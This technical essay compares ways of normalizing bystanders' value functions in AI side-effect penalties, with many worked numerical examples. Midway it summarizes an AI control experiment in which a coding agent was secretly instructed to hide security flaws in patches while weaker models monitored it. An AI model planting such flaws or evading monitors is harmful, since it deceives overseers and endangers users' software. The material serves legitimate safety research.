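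A commenter on *Towards a new impact measure*, Turner's earlier post about AUP, raised another problem with basing the unit on one chosen action. If people know and accept that action, but any other action makes them slightly more likely to switch the agent off, the agent would be unable to take any other action, however harmless.

### A denominator for each person

Dividing each loss by the same person's attainable value cancels that person's unit. Multiplying Ben's values by 1,000 turns 0.3 ÷ 1 into 300 ÷ 1,000, which is still 0.3. If hasty choices make all of a person's learned values too low by the same factor, that error cancels too, as it does when dividing by the range.

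Normalization also removes part of the difference between horizons. For someone who receives one point per step, a lasting loss of 0.1 points per step is a tenth of their value whether γ is 0.9 or 0.99. A one-time loss of 5 points, however, is half of their value when γ is 0.9 and a twentieth when γ is 0.99.

In the running example, Ana dominates under both the sum rule and the maximin rule because she has only 40 points on a scale that reaches 1,000, and the action takes half of them. If she had started at 800 and lost the same 20 points, her loss would have counted as 0.025 and Ben would have dominated instead. Under range normalization, her loss counts as 0.02 in both situations. Dividing by attainable value therefore gives more protection to people who are badly off by their own standards, which range and variance normalization don't do.

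Separate denominators also change the size of the penalty. With a shared SCALE, the penalty can't exceed 1 as long as all values are positive. With a separate denominator for each bystander, it can reach 3 for three bystanders and 100 for 100. An agent that can earn one point by an action that ruins everybody would refrain at any penalty weight above 1/3 with three bystanders and above 0.01 with 100. Dividing by the number of bystanders, as the SafeLife version does with goals, would restore the threshold of 1, but each added bystander would then weaken the protection of the others, as the neighbor with the large numbers did.

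### When the zero point decides

Adding a constant to a person's values changes a proportional loss, because a value is in its denominator, but it doesn't change the loss itself.

Adding 960 to all of Ana's values is the same, at a discount factor of 0.99, as giving her an extra 9.6 points at every step, whatever happens. Her choices and her loss of 20 stay the same, but her attainable value rises to 1,000 and her normalized loss falls from 0.5 to 0.02. Ben now has the largest normalized loss. The agent can't tell which version of Ana's values is right, since watching people's behavior never determines the constant in their rewards.

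The two kinds of denominator fail in opposite ways:

| Change, none of which affects anyone's choices | One shared denominator | A denominator for each person |
|---|---|---|
| All values multiplied by 10 | No effect | No effect |
| Ben's values multiplied by 1,000 | Ben's share rises from 1% to 91% | No effect |
| 960 added to Ana's values | Shares unchanged; penalty falls from 0.33 to 0.03 | Ana's loss falls from 0.5 to 0.02; Ben's share rises from 30% to 58% |

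The problem gets worse as a person's attainable value approaches zero. If we subtract 49.9 from all of Cara's values, her attainable value falls to 0.1 and her loss of 10 counts as 100. Small errors in estimating attainable value also have larger effects. If a person's true attainable value is 2 and the agent estimates it as 1, a loss of one point counts as 1.0 instead of 0.5.

When a person's value is negative, dividing by it turns a penalty into a bonus. The cook's value in the tidy kitchen is −6, and the misplaced salt lowers her value by one point, so the agent's penalty would be 1 ÷ (−6) = −0.17, which is a bonus. Negative values are common in this literature. In Alamdari and colleagues' shared-key experiment, the second agent ends with −33 points if it gets the key and −123 if it doesn't. Keeping the key from it would count as a loss of 90 ÷ (−33) = −2.7, again a bonus.

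Taking the absolute value of the denominator fixes the sign but reverses the priorities. A cook one step from dinner has a value of −1, so an extra step counts as 1.0. For a cook 60 steps away, whose value is −60, the same extra step counts as 0.017. Dividing by the attainable value gives most protection to those who have least when values are positive, but to those who are almost finished when values are step costs.

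A designer can remove the arbitrariness by measuring each person's value from the worst state in the reference set. This gives the same 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 as the version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution for losses, which divides by the most each person could lose. The normalizer no longer depends on the unit or the zero point, but it needs a reference set again, and an error in the value of one bad state can distort it.

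### Many small losses

AUP recomputes SCALE in every state. If an agent likewise normalizes by each person's attainable value in the current state, the total penalty for a harm depends on how the agent divides the harm into steps.

Suppose Ana's value would stay the same if the agent did nothing, and the agent takes 1% of her remaining value at each of 100 steps. Each step adds 0.01 to the penalty, for a total of 1.0, but she still has 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of her original value. Causing the same 63% loss in a single step would add only 0.63. Taking everything in a single step would add 1.0, the same as the gradual 63% loss.

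The effect shows up even in the running example:

| How Ana falls from 40 to 20 | Total charge |
|---|---|
| One step of 20 points | 0.50 |
| Two steps of 10 points | 10/40 + 10/30 = 0.58 |
| Twenty steps of one point | 0.68 |

An agent that has decided to harm someone therefore receives a smaller total penalty if it does all the harm at once. Raw losses and losses divided by a fixed range or standard deviation don't have this problem, since twenty losses of one point count the same as one loss of 20.

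If the penalty also counts gains, as the original AUP penalty does, it is larger for returning points than for taking them. Taking 20 of Ana's 40 points gives a penalty of 20/40 = 0.5. Returning them gives a penalty of 20/20 = 1.0, because the agent now divides the change by the 20 points she has left. An agent that has harmed her therefore has a reason not to undo the harm.

The sum of many small proportional losses approximates a simpler quantity. Write V₀ for a person's value at the start, Vₜ for the value after step t, and fₜ for the fraction lost at that step. Then Vₜ = Vₜ₋₁ · (1 − fₜ). Taking logarithms and adding up over n steps gives

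ln V₀ − ln Vₙ = −Σ ln(1 − fₜ) = Σ fₜ + Σ fₜ²/2 + …

When the fractions are small, the squares hardly matter, and the total charge Σ fₜ is approximately the fall in the logarithm of the person's value. For 100 losses of 1%, the charge is 1.0 and the fall in the logarithm is 1.005. The sum over all bystanders is then approximately

Σ (ln Vᵢ at the start − ln Vᵢ at the end)

which is the fall in the logarithm of the product of everybody's values, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. This holds as long as nobody gains along the way, since the penalty gives no credit for gains. An agent that renormalizes at every step and does its harm gradually is therefore penalized approximately for lowering that product.

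Economists call the product of people's utilities Nash welfare, after John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem. Multiplying Ben's values by 1,000 multiplies the product by 1,000 both before and after the action, so the fall in its logarithm stays the same, but adding a constant to his values changes the fall. Nash set each person's zero point at the utility they would get without an agreement. A side-effect penalty can't measure values from the baseline in the same way, because everyone's baseline value would then be zero, and zero has no logarithm.

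A designer could use the logarithm directly and set the penalty to ln Vᵢ(baseline) − ln Vᵢ(outcome). This removes the path dependence because the intermediate logarithms cancel. In the running example, the penalty would be 0.69 for Ana, 0.36 for Ben and 0.22 for Cara. But as a person's value approaches zero, the penalty grows without limit. Ben's reference values are all 0 or 1, so any action that moved him from 1 to 0 would carry an infinite penalty. No task reward could outweigh it, even if only the color of his gate were at stake.

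Alternatively, the designer could fix each person's denominator at the start. One hundred losses of 1% would then add up to 0.63. But the denominators would become outdated. If Ana's situation improved from 40 to 800, a loss of 20 points would still count as half of everything she has.

### Letting the weight adjust itself

The choice of λ has so far fallen to the designer. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let it change while the agent is working. They replace AUP's value functions with the scores of several overseers, which can be smaller AI models or any other source of numbers. The agent gives every possible action a a utility U(a), and the penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for that action and for a safe default action a₀:

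Δ(a) = Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

The agent takes the action with the highest U(a) − λ · Δ(a). It then observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, which measures whether something went wrong, and updates the weight:

λ ← λ + η · (ℓ − α)

Here α is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η is the size of the adjustment. The weight rises after a harmful action and slowly falls otherwise. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss ends up at or below α, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof assumes that the default action is harmless and that the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from it.

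The method was tested on 300 real software problems. A coding agent wrote three patches for each, and in half the cases it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten weaker models reviewed the patches. Without oversight, 55% of the chosen patches contained a planted flaw and 29% solved the problem. With a target of 10%, 9.7% contained a planted flaw and 15.3% solved the problem. Always choosing the least thorough patch, which was the safe default, would have solved 12%.

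Overman and Bayati leave out SCALE because they tune λ anyway, and tuning λ can do whatever SCALE can. When they increased the number of overseers from one to ten, the penalties grew, the tuned λ fell to compensate, and the rate of flawed patches stayed near the target. If every overseer's scores became ten times as large, a tenth of the old λ would produce the same choices.

A single λ multiplies the whole sum, however, so it can't change the overseers' weights relative to one another. The coding test doesn't reveal this, because all ten reviewers had the same instructions and 1-to-10 scale. In a second test, on text-based games, five overseers scored harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust from 0 to 10. The sum treats a point of harm as equal to a point of fairness, whatever the value of λ.

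Overman and Bayati also compared their method with a fixed λ in a grid world where an agent crosses the territory of eight species. The agent caused harm on about 23% of steps with either weight, but earned a total reward of 70 with the adjustable weight and 62 with the fixed one. The auxiliary goals subtracted one point per animal, whatever its species, so they already shared a unit. Because those rewards are never positive, the original SCALE would have failed there.

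With bystanders, the relative weights determine who suffers the permitted harm. Suppose that an agent alternates between two opportunities, each worth 25 points of task reward. Ana loses 20 points if the agent takes one, and Ben loses 0.3 if it takes the other. The penalty counts only losses and is not normalized. The agent then spares Ana when λ is at least 1.25, but it spares Ben only when λ is at least 83. Let λ start at 0, with the step size of 0.3 from the coding test and a target of 5%. The agent harms Ana three times and Ben about 300 times before λ reaches 83. After that it harms only Ben, on about 5% of its steps, as the theorem guarantees.

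If Ben's values had been 1,000 times as large, the agent would have avoided harming him once λ reached 0.083. The weight would have settled near 1.25, and all the permitted harm would have fallen on Ana.

Removing λ doesn't solve this. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) puts an AUP penalty strictly ahead of the agent's task, so the agent pursues the task only after making the penalty as small as possible. Its auxiliary utilities lie between 0 and 1. One, for example, is 1 if the shutdown button still works and 0 if it doesn't. Relative weights don't matter when the agent can avoid all harm, because the penalty is zero whatever they are, but when it has to harm either Ana or Ben, the units determine which one it harms.

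A designer could instead give each bystander a separate weight λᵢ and adjust it after observing whether that person was harmed. In the example, Ana's weight would settle near 1.25 and Ben's near 83, and the agent would harm each of them on about 5% of its steps. Multiplying Ben's values by 1,000 would eventually lower his weight a thousandfold and would not change the result. The theorem by Overman and Bayati covers only a single weight, so this version would need its own proof. It would equalize how often people are harmed but not how badly, and someone would have to define what counts as harm for each person. Overman and Bayati also warn that controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and a bystander may suffer only one such event.

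## The states over which the scale is computed

So far, each range and standard deviation has been computed over a reference set of 100 equally weighted states. A designer choosing this set could use the outcomes of the present decision, every state the agent could bring about, every state the bystander could reach unaided, or every state that might come up in any decision.

Suppose the agent could move Ana anywhere between 0 and 100 and Ben between his two levels, but Cara only between 40 and 50, because it has no means of causing her disaster. Suppose also that by their own efforts Ana could end up anywhere between 20 and 60, Ben at either level, and Cara anywhere between 25 and 50. Range normalization then gives these losses:

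| Reference set | Ana | Ben | Cara | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The present decision (act or do nothing) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Nobody's |
| States the agent can bring about | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | Cara's |
| States each person can reach unaided | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Ana's |
| All 100 reference states | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Ben's |

The action and the value functions are the same in every row. Cara dominates in the second row because a loss of 10 is the worst the agent can do to her. In the third row, a more capable person has a wider range, so the same loss counts for less than it would for someone with the same tastes but fewer means.

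In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord use Sen's terms "narrow" and "broad" for the two extremes. A narrow method computes a new scale for each decision, as Lockhart proposed for moral theories. A broad method, which they prefer, computes one scale across all the decisions that might arise.

### Narrow scales and majority votes

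One reason is that narrow scales can produce preferences that run in a circle. Suppose a delivery robot has to leave a large crate in the hall, in the yard or on the landing. The baseline is the building without the crate, and three neighbors lose the following amounts:

| | Hall | Yard | Landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Emil | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Faye | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Suppose only the hall and the yard are free. Dina and Faye would each lose one point less with the crate in the hall, and Emil would lose two points less with it in the yard. Narrow range normalization divides Dina's and Faye's losses by 1 and Emil's by 2, so each has one unit at stake. The losses then total 4.5 for the hall and 5.5 for the yard, and the robot chooses the hall. Variance normalization would give each neighbor two units instead of one, with the same result. When there are only two outcomes, either method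 gives everyone who is not indifferent the same amount at stake, so the sum becomes a majority vote.

By the same calculation, the yard beats the landing, with Dina and Emil in favor, and the landing beats the hall, with Emil and Faye in favor. A robot given these choices one after another would carry the crate from the hall to the landing, to the yard, and back to the hall, and never stop. With each move, two neighbors gain one point each and the third loses two. The maximin rule cycles here too, since the largest normalized loss is 2 for the winning location in each pair and 3 for the losing one.

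A broad scale prevents the cycle. If each pair of places comes up equally often, everyone's average range is 4/3. Dividing all losses by 4/3 makes the total 4.5 for every place, so the robot has no reason to move the crate. The cycle also depends on the baseline. If the robot compared each move with leaving the crate where it is, any move would harm someone, and staying would carry no penalty.

MacAskill and colleagues prove the general result with three theories that have credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and rank three options in rotation. The pairwise winners form a cycle, with combined credences of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 on the winning sides. No narrow statistical method can avoid this cycle, because with two options such a method uses only which one each theory prefers. MacAskill and colleagues see the cycles as a reason to reject narrow methods, though not necessarily a decisive one. Among bystanders,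 the cycle would disappear if one neighbor's caring coefficient exceeded the sum of the other two, but only because that neighbor would win every vote.

They give more weight to the other reason, which is that a narrow scale cannot reflect that a decision matters more to one party than to another. Whether to lie may be a minor question for a utilitarian and a grave one for a Kantian, but a narrow scale makes the stakes equal. In the crate example, Emil had twice as much at stake as either of the others, and the narrow scale removed that difference.

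### Which decisions, and how likely

A broad scale needs a list of possible decisions and a weight for each. Sepielli suggested using every conceivable option. MacAskill and colleagues object that on many moral views the worth of an option depends on what else is available, so a single list of options cannot have fixed values. They propose instead taking the range or variance of value within each set of options the decision-maker might face, then averaging these, weighted by the probability of facing each set. Their objection is weaker for value functions, which assign a number to a state regardless of the alternatives.

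Those probabilities change as the decision-maker learns, and the scale would change with them. She could then face a choice where she ought to take one option even though she knows that, after taking it, she would wish she had taken the other. To avoid this, MacAskill and colleagues use her fundamental prior, the probabilities she would assign before receiving any evidence, which never change.

The people to whom the method is applied might have different priors. MacAskill and colleagues reply that anyone who adds up people's preferences needs a single set of probabilities anyway. They cite John Broome's argument that if people disagree about probabilities, a society's preferences cannot both be coherent and respect unanimous preferences.

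An AI agent has no obvious fundamental prior, so the designer has to supply the weights. Under variance normalization, these weights matter a great deal. If Cara's disaster has a weight of one in 100, her loss of 10 counts as 1.01. At one in ten it would count as 0.33, and at one in 10,000 as 10. Two designers who agree about what Cara wants could therefore disagree thirtyfold about how much to protect her, only because they chose different weights for the disaster. Under range normalization, her loss counts as 0.1 at any of these weights, as long as the disaster is in the reference set.

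MacAskill and colleagues concede that broad scales are much harder to use. A decision-maker would have to know roughly where an option lies among all possible options, whereas a narrow scale requires comparing only the options at hand. They do not consider this a strong objection, because they are proposing a criterion of what is right, not a procedure for deciding.

The designer of a penalty cannot give that answer, since the agent has to compute the number. Learned value functions make the computation possible because they assign a value to any state, but they are least reliable in the remote situations that a broad set adds. The agent also has to estimate the scale from samples. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, argued that enumerating every possible action or policy is often infeasible, and that some form of variance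 would probably be the easiest scale to estimate by sampling. But a random sample of 100 states has a 37% chance of missing a disaster that occurs in one state in a hundred, and if it does, Cara's spread would be zero.

### Disasters that the agent cannot cause

Suppose that Cara's disaster really is worth −950, not −50. Her variance-normalized loss then falls from 1.01 to 0.10, as it did when the agent merely misjudged the disaster. Ben's loss stays at 0.60, which is now 78% of the summed penalty. The penalty falls from 1.67 to 0.77, so with a task reward of 1 and a penalty weight of 1, the agent would now act instead of refraining.

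The action has the same effect on Cara in both cases, and nothing the agent can do leads to the disaster. This makes the case stranger than the doomsday experiment, in which the agent could have chosen the disastrous action. A defender of broad sets could reply that 10 points are a smaller part of what Cara cares about if she has so much more to fear. That is a reasonable way to measure how large a loss is in someone's life, but an odd reason for a robot to take less care around her.

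Armstrong's post suggests computing the scale over policies instead of states. We take the bystander's expected value under each policy the agent could follow, and the scale is the range or spread of those values. If Cara's disaster has a 1% chance of happening whatever the agent does, it lowers her expected value by the same amount under every policy, so it does not change the scale. If the agent cannot affect a person, that person's range is zero, but there is also no loss to divide by it.

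Another commenter complained that under range normalization "extremely counterfactual counterfactuals" still determine the agent's behavior. Armstrong answered that the extremes are expected values under a policy, not the best and worst things that could happen, which makes the method somewhat less extreme. But the set of policies still includes one in which the robot devotes itself to ruining Cara. A robot that could ruin her would give her everyday losses less weight than one that could not, just as access to the gas main reduced the weight of a neighbor's losses.

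### Measuring from a random policy

Armstrong developed these ideas with MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, but reached a different conclusion. He regards the worst policy as a poor reference point because an agent that works for someone should not follow it, and because letting it affect the scale seems to invite extortion. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he favors max-mean normalization, which divides by the difference in value between the best policy and the average one. The average represents an agent that acts at random, and an agent with a single goal has the job of moving the outcome from random to best.

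Sepielli had mentioned the same gap between best and mean, and MacAskill and colleagues rejected it because it treats mirror-image value functions differently. The gap measures how much better the agent could do for a person than by acting at random. Someone whom the agent can easily harm but hardly help has a small gap, so a penalty on harm counts that person's losses heavily. A designer might welcome this protection for people who have little to gain from the robot, but the weight on their losses grows without limit as the gap shrinks.

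Armstrong also found that variance over policies can change when the agent gains information that nobody cares about. Suppose Dina cares only about what the robot does when it rains, and Emil only about what it does on dry days. Rainy and dry days are equally likely, and on each the robot chooses between two actions, worth 1 and −1 to the person who cares about that weather. If all policies have equal weight, both people have a standard deviation of 0.5. Now the robot gets a camera, and on rainy days it can see whether the number of pigeons on the roof is odd. Its policies can then specify different actions for odd and even numbers. Dina's expected value now averages two independent choices, so her standard deviation falls to 0.35 and her losses count 1.4 times as much as before, although her range is still 1.

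This objection applies to variance over policies, not to the version that MacAskill and colleagues prefer. They average the variance of each decision, weighted by the decision's probability, and splitting a rainy day into two equally weighted kinds leaves that average unchanged. Range also passes this test, along with the tests for copies and mirror images. Armstrong concludes that range, the simplest method, has the best formal properties, although he thinks its reference to the worst policy is hard to justify.

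### Measuring from someone else's goal

A year or so later, Armstrong had doubts about the random policy too. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019), he points out that "random" is ambiguous. An agent that types letters at random will type a one-letter command more often than a longer one, and it is unclear how to count an option that opens up twenty further choices. Worse, a random policy does things that nobody would ever want.

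He replaces it with the random dictator, a policy that picks one of the people by lot and then does whatever is best for that person. The normalizer becomes

Vᵢ(policy best for i) − Vᵢ(random dictator)

which is what person i would gain if the agent pursued i's goal for certain instead of drawing lots. Copies of an option make no difference, and an option that is nobody's favorite has no effect on the scale.

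The agent uses the lottery only to set the scale, not to choose what to do. Suppose each of four neighbors wants the courtyard for a different hobby, worth 1 to that neighbor and 0 to the others, and a garden would be worth 0.5 to each of them. The random dictator would never choose the garden and gives each neighbor an expected value of 0.25, so everyone's normalizer is 0.75. In normalized units, the garden is worth 2.67 in total and any hobby only 1.33, so the agent plants the garden.

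Each person's scale now depends on what the others want, a weakness Armstrong calls double counting. Suppose nine of ten neighbors want the same thing and the tenth wants something else, and each assigns a value of 1 to getting what they want and 0 to not getting it. The random dictator gives the nine an expected value of 0.9 and the tenth 0.1, so the normalizers are 0.1 and 0.9. A complete loss then counts as 10 for each of the nine and 1.11 for the tenth, so the nine together outweigh the tenth by 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. If all ten agree, every normalizer is zero and any loss counts as infinite. Armstrong accepts this when the agent is choosing among goals, because anyone with a zero normalizer does as well as possible under any one person's best policy. In a penalty, an infinite weight would forbid even trivial harm.

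### When to compute the scale

A scale based on future prospects changes as time passes. Suppose Emil has an exam tomorrow, and the robot's behavior tonight could change his value by 100 points, but after the exam nothing it does will change his value by more than 2. An evening of vacuuming lowers his value by one point. That loss counts as 0.01 on tonight's scale and will count as 0.5 on next week's. If vacuuming next week would spare Dina a loss that counts as 0.1, the robot plans tonight to do it but cancels when the day comes, even though nobody's wishes have changed.

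Computing the scale only once removes the reversal, but the result then depends heavily on when it is computed. If it were computed tonight, Emil's ordinary evenings would get almost no protection for as long as the robot served the building. With next week's scale, failing the exam would have counted as 50 times his whole range.

Learning causes the same problem. A commenter on *Best utility normalisation method to date?* asked what happens when a person sets the scales while unsure how large the universe is. Total utilitarianism, whose stakes grow with the number of lives, then gets almost all of the person's effort if the universe turns out to be larger than expected, and almost none if it turns out to be smaller. Armstrong considered computing a separate scale for each possible size, but noticed that total utilitarianism would then have less weight in large universes and more in small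 ones, and left the question open. These separate scales are narrow too, so they can't reflect that more is at stake in some cases than in others.

### Exaggeration

Bystanders who know how the scale works may try to influence it. Suppose the agent adds up everyone's normalized values and picks the outcome with the highest total, and someone has no idea which outcomes are close to winning. Raising the reported value of one outcome relative to another then has the same chance of tipping the decision for every pair. If u is the person's true value for each outcome, ū its average, and v the reported value after normalization, the expected benefit is proportional to

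Σ v · (u − ū)

Range normalization only requires v to lie between 0 and 1, so the sum is largest when v is 1 for every outcome better than average and 0 for every other. Someone with true values of 100, 60, 20 and 0 does best by reporting 1, 1, 0 and 0, which yields 70. An honest report of 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 yields 59. For the same reason, voters who score candidates on a fixed scale in a large election usually do best by giving everyone either the top or the bottom score.

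Variance normalization fixes the spread of v instead. The sum is then proportional to the correlation between the reported and true values, which reaches its maximum of 1 only for an honest report. The two-level report has a correlation of 0.91, so a person who submits it loses 9% of their influence. Stretching the values towards the extremes raises their standard deviation, and dividing by this larger number removes more than the exaggeration gained.

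This result requires the person to know nothing about the other people's values, a condition that Armstrong's post attaches to Cotton-Barratt's work. It also requires the weights in the reference set to match the person's own beliefs about which outcomes could happen. Suppose the person learns that only the outcomes worth 60 and 20 could happen. Under range normalization, reporting them as 1 and 0 increases the gap between them from 0.4 to 1, a factor of 2.5. Under variance normalization, the best lie is to report the best and worst outcomes as equal and place the two possible outcomes at equal distances above and below them. This increases the gap from 1.04 to 2.83 standard deviations, a factor of 2.7. With this much knowledge, the person gains slightly more from lying under variance normalization than under range normalization.

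People affected by a penalty on losses often have this kind of knowledge, because they can see what the robot is about to do. Suppose states like the outcome of its action make up 1% of the reference set, and Ana convinces the agent that she minds only these states. Under variance normalization, her loss would count as about 10 instead of 0.07. Exaggeration gains her less under range normalization, where it can raise her loss from 0.02 to 1.0.

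She would again have to act the part, and few people would go that far to keep a robot quiet. But a bystander may also be a software agent, whose operator can edit its reward function in a minute. Under the random-dictator scale, such an agent could also name as its favorite a policy that is slightly worse for itself but ruinous for the others, as a commenter on Armstrong's 2019 post described. That lowers what the others can expect from the lottery, which increases their normalizers and shrinks their losses.

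No choice of scale removes the incentive to lie altogether. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that every normalization that respects unanimous preferences, and does not always match one person's, can reward lying in some situation.

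## Whose loss decides the penalty under each normalization

Ana loses 20 points from the agent's action, Ben loses 0.3 and Cara loses 10. Each cell in the table below gives a person's normalized loss, then their share of the summed penalty. The range and standard deviation come from the 100 reference states.

| | Ana | Ben | Cara | Sum | Maximin | Who dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw losses | 20 (66%) | 0.3 (1%) | 10 (33%) | 30.3 | 20 | Ana |
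| Range | 0.02 (5%) | 0.3 (71%) | 0.1 (24%) | 0.42 | 0.3 | Ben |
| Variance | 0.07 (4%) | 0.6 (36%) | 1.01 (60%) | 1.67 | 1.01 | Cara |
| Attainable utility | 0.5 (50%) | 0.3 (30%) | 0.2 (20%) | 1.0 | 0.5 | Ana |

Ana has the largest loss both in raw values and under attainable-utility normalization, but for unrelated reasons. Her raw loss is the largest because her values are large numbers, and dividing them all by 10 would make Cara's loss the largest instead. Under attainable-utility normalization, Ana's loss is the largest because she had only 40 points left to lose, and dividing her values by 10 would not change the result.

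### Three routes, each harming one person

Suppose the agent has to deliver a parcel and can take three equally fast routes. Ana loses 20 points if it takes the first, Ben loses 0.3 if it takes the second, and Cara loses 10 if it takes the third. The delivery is important enough that the agent will take one of them. Since each route harms only one person, the sum rule and the maximin rule give the same penalty, and the agent's choice depends only on the normalizer.

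| | Route past Ana | Route past Ben | Route past Cara | Whom the agent harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw losses | 20 | 0.3 | 10 | Ben |
| Range | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Ana |
| Variance | 0.07 | 0.6 | 1.01 | Ana |
| Attainable utility | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Cara |

The agent harms whoever has the smallest normalized loss, so knowing whose loss is largest isn't enough to predict its route. Ben's loss is largest under range normalization and Cara's is largest under variance normalization, but the agent takes the route past Ana in both cases.

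Write N for a person's normalizer. The agent harms person i rather than person j when Lᵢ/Nᵢ is smaller than Lⱼ/Nⱼ, which is the same as

Nᵢ / Nⱼ > Lᵢ / Lⱼ

When the agent chooses which of two people to harm, as in each pair in the next table, it therefore harms the first if the ratio of their normalizers (first to second) is above the ratio of their losses, and the second if it is below.

| Pair | Ratio of losses | Raw | Range | Variance | Attainable utility |
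|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana to Ben | 67 | 1 | 1,000 | 583 | 40 |
| Ana to Cara | 2 | 1 | 10 | 29 | 0.8 |
| Cara to Ben | 33 | 1 | 100 | 20 | 50 |

We can also use the rule to work out how large an error in a normalizer must be to change the agent's choice. Under range normalization, the agent keeps choosing the route past Ana until the estimate of her range falls from 1,000 to below 200. Under attainable-utility normalization, it stops choosing the route past Cara when the estimate of her attainable value falls from 50 to below 33.

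When an action affects several people, the same ratio is the rate at which the sum rule trades one person's points for another's. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) makes this point about composite indices, which rank countries or universities by a weighted sum of scores. The ratio of two weights is how much one score must rise to make up for a one-point fall in the other. A bystander's weight is 1/N. With range normalization, the agent would accept any loss to Ana under 1,000 points to spare Ben one point, although she has only 40. With attainable-utility normalization, it would let her lose almost all of her 40 points to spare Ben from losing everything he has.

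### A large share of the penalty can mean no influence

Suppose Ana loses half of her attainable value on every route, and the routes differ only in what they do to Ben and Cara. Ana's loss then makes up most of the penalty on every route, but under the sum rule it doesn't affect which route is chosen, because it is the same on all of them.

The maximin rule handles this case badly. A route that harms only Ana and a route on which Ben also loses 0.3 both have a penalty of 0.5, so the agent has no reason to spare Ben. When one person's loss is unavoidable, the rule doesn't protect anyone whose loss is smaller.

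Paruolo and colleagues measure each part's influence on a total by the share of the total's variation it explains. In their example, a university dean gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work, but the publication scores have seven times the variance of either of the others. If the scores are uncorrelated, publications explain 78% of the variation in the total, and the other two explain 11% each. The preprint gives 1.6% for each of the other two, which must be a slip, since the shares have to add up to 100%.

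Giving the scores equal variances doesn't equalize their influence either. If teaching and administrative work have a correlation of 0.7, each explains 66% of the variation in the total, and publications explain 23%. (These shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%.) Paruolo and colleagues found similar mismatches in six real indices. For most of them, no set of non-negative weights could have given each score the importance the index's developers announced.

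The normalized losses in a penalty, taken across the actions the agent could take, correspond to the scores in an index. If Ben and Cara share a flat and the same noise disturbs both, their losses rise and fall together, and the two of them affect the agent's choices more than Ana does. This seems right for bystanders, since harming two people should count for more than harming one, but it is a nuisance in an index, where teaching and administrative work may partly measure the same thing.

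### When the sum and maximin rules disagree

Suppose the agent can give Dina and Emil a normalized loss of 0.2 each, or give Faye a loss of 0.3. The penalties are 0.4 and 0.3 under the sum rule, so the agent harms Faye. Under the maximin rule they are 0.2 and 0.3, so it harms Dina and Emil. Changing Faye's normalizer can remove the disagreement in either direction:

| Faye's normalizer | Faye's normalized loss | Sum rule | Maximin rule |
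|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 0.6 | Harm Dina and Emil | Harm Dina and Emil |
| Unchanged | 0.3 | Harm Faye | Harm Dina and Emil |
| Doubled | 0.15 | Harm Faye | Harm Faye |

The two rules disagree only while Faye's loss is between 0.2, the larger of the other two losses, and 0.4, their total. This interval widens with the number of people. If the alternative is a loss of 0.2 for each of 100 neighbors, the rules disagree whenever her loss is between 0.2 and 20. If her loss counts as 2, her normalizer could be wrong by a factor of almost ten in either direction without changing the choice under either rule, so the choice of rule matters more here than the choice of unit.

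Under the maximin rule, the normalizer also determines whether a person's loss affects the penalty at all. The original action harms all three bystanders. With raw losses, the penalty is Ana's 20, and Ben could lose his whole point without changing it. With range normalization, the penalty is Ben's 0.3, and Ana could lose all 40 of her remaining points without changing it, because they would count as only 0.04. With variance normalization, the penalty is Cara's 1.01, and Ana could still lose all 40 points without changing it, because they would count as only 0.14.

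This can't happen with attainable-utility normalization if everyone's values are positive and can't fall below zero. The largest possible normalized loss is then 1, for someone who loses everything. But smaller losses can still have no effect on the penalty. If Ana's normalized loss is 0.5, Ben could lose half a point and Cara 25 points without raising the penalty.

### Maximin over levels instead of losses

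The worst-off form in *Be Considerate* applies maximin to people's levels (how well off they end up) instead of their losses, which can protect a different person. In raw values, Ben is the worst off after the original action. Ana is the worst off if we set each person's mean over the reference states to zero and then divide by either the range or the standard deviation. The three people's levels are −0.48, 0.2 and −0.09 with the range, and −1.65, 0.4 and −0.90 with the standard deviation.

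An agent that maximizes the level of the worst-off person would choose differently among the three delivery routes:

| | Smallest normalized loss | Highest level for the worst-off person |
|---|---|---|
| Raw values | Harm Ben | Harm Ana or Cara |
| Range, means at zero | Harm Ana | Harm Ben or Cara |
| Variance, means at zero | Harm Ana | Harm Ben or Cara |
| Attainable utility | Harm Cara | Harm Cara |

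In the first three rows, the person harmed under one version is the only person spared under the other. Ben's raw loss is small and his raw level is the lowest because his numbers are small. Ana's loss looks small on her 1,000-point scale, but 40 points is a very low level on that scale, and it is the lowest whichever route the agent takes. In the last row, dividing by attainable value puts everyone's baseline at 1, so a person's level after the action is 1 minus their normalized loss. The two versions therefore always agree unless somebody gains.

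Multiplying Ben's values by 1,000, which only changes their unit, raises both his loss and his level. An agent that compares losses then protects him more, while one that compares levels protects him less.

Hall, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria*, show the effect on levels in a simulation of electric-car charging. Two identical drivers share one unit of charge. Each driver's cost combines the price of electricity with how far the battery falls short of the desired level. Many divisions of the charge are stable, meaning that neither driver could do better by changing only their own charging, and the first driver's share in these ranges from 18% to 82%.

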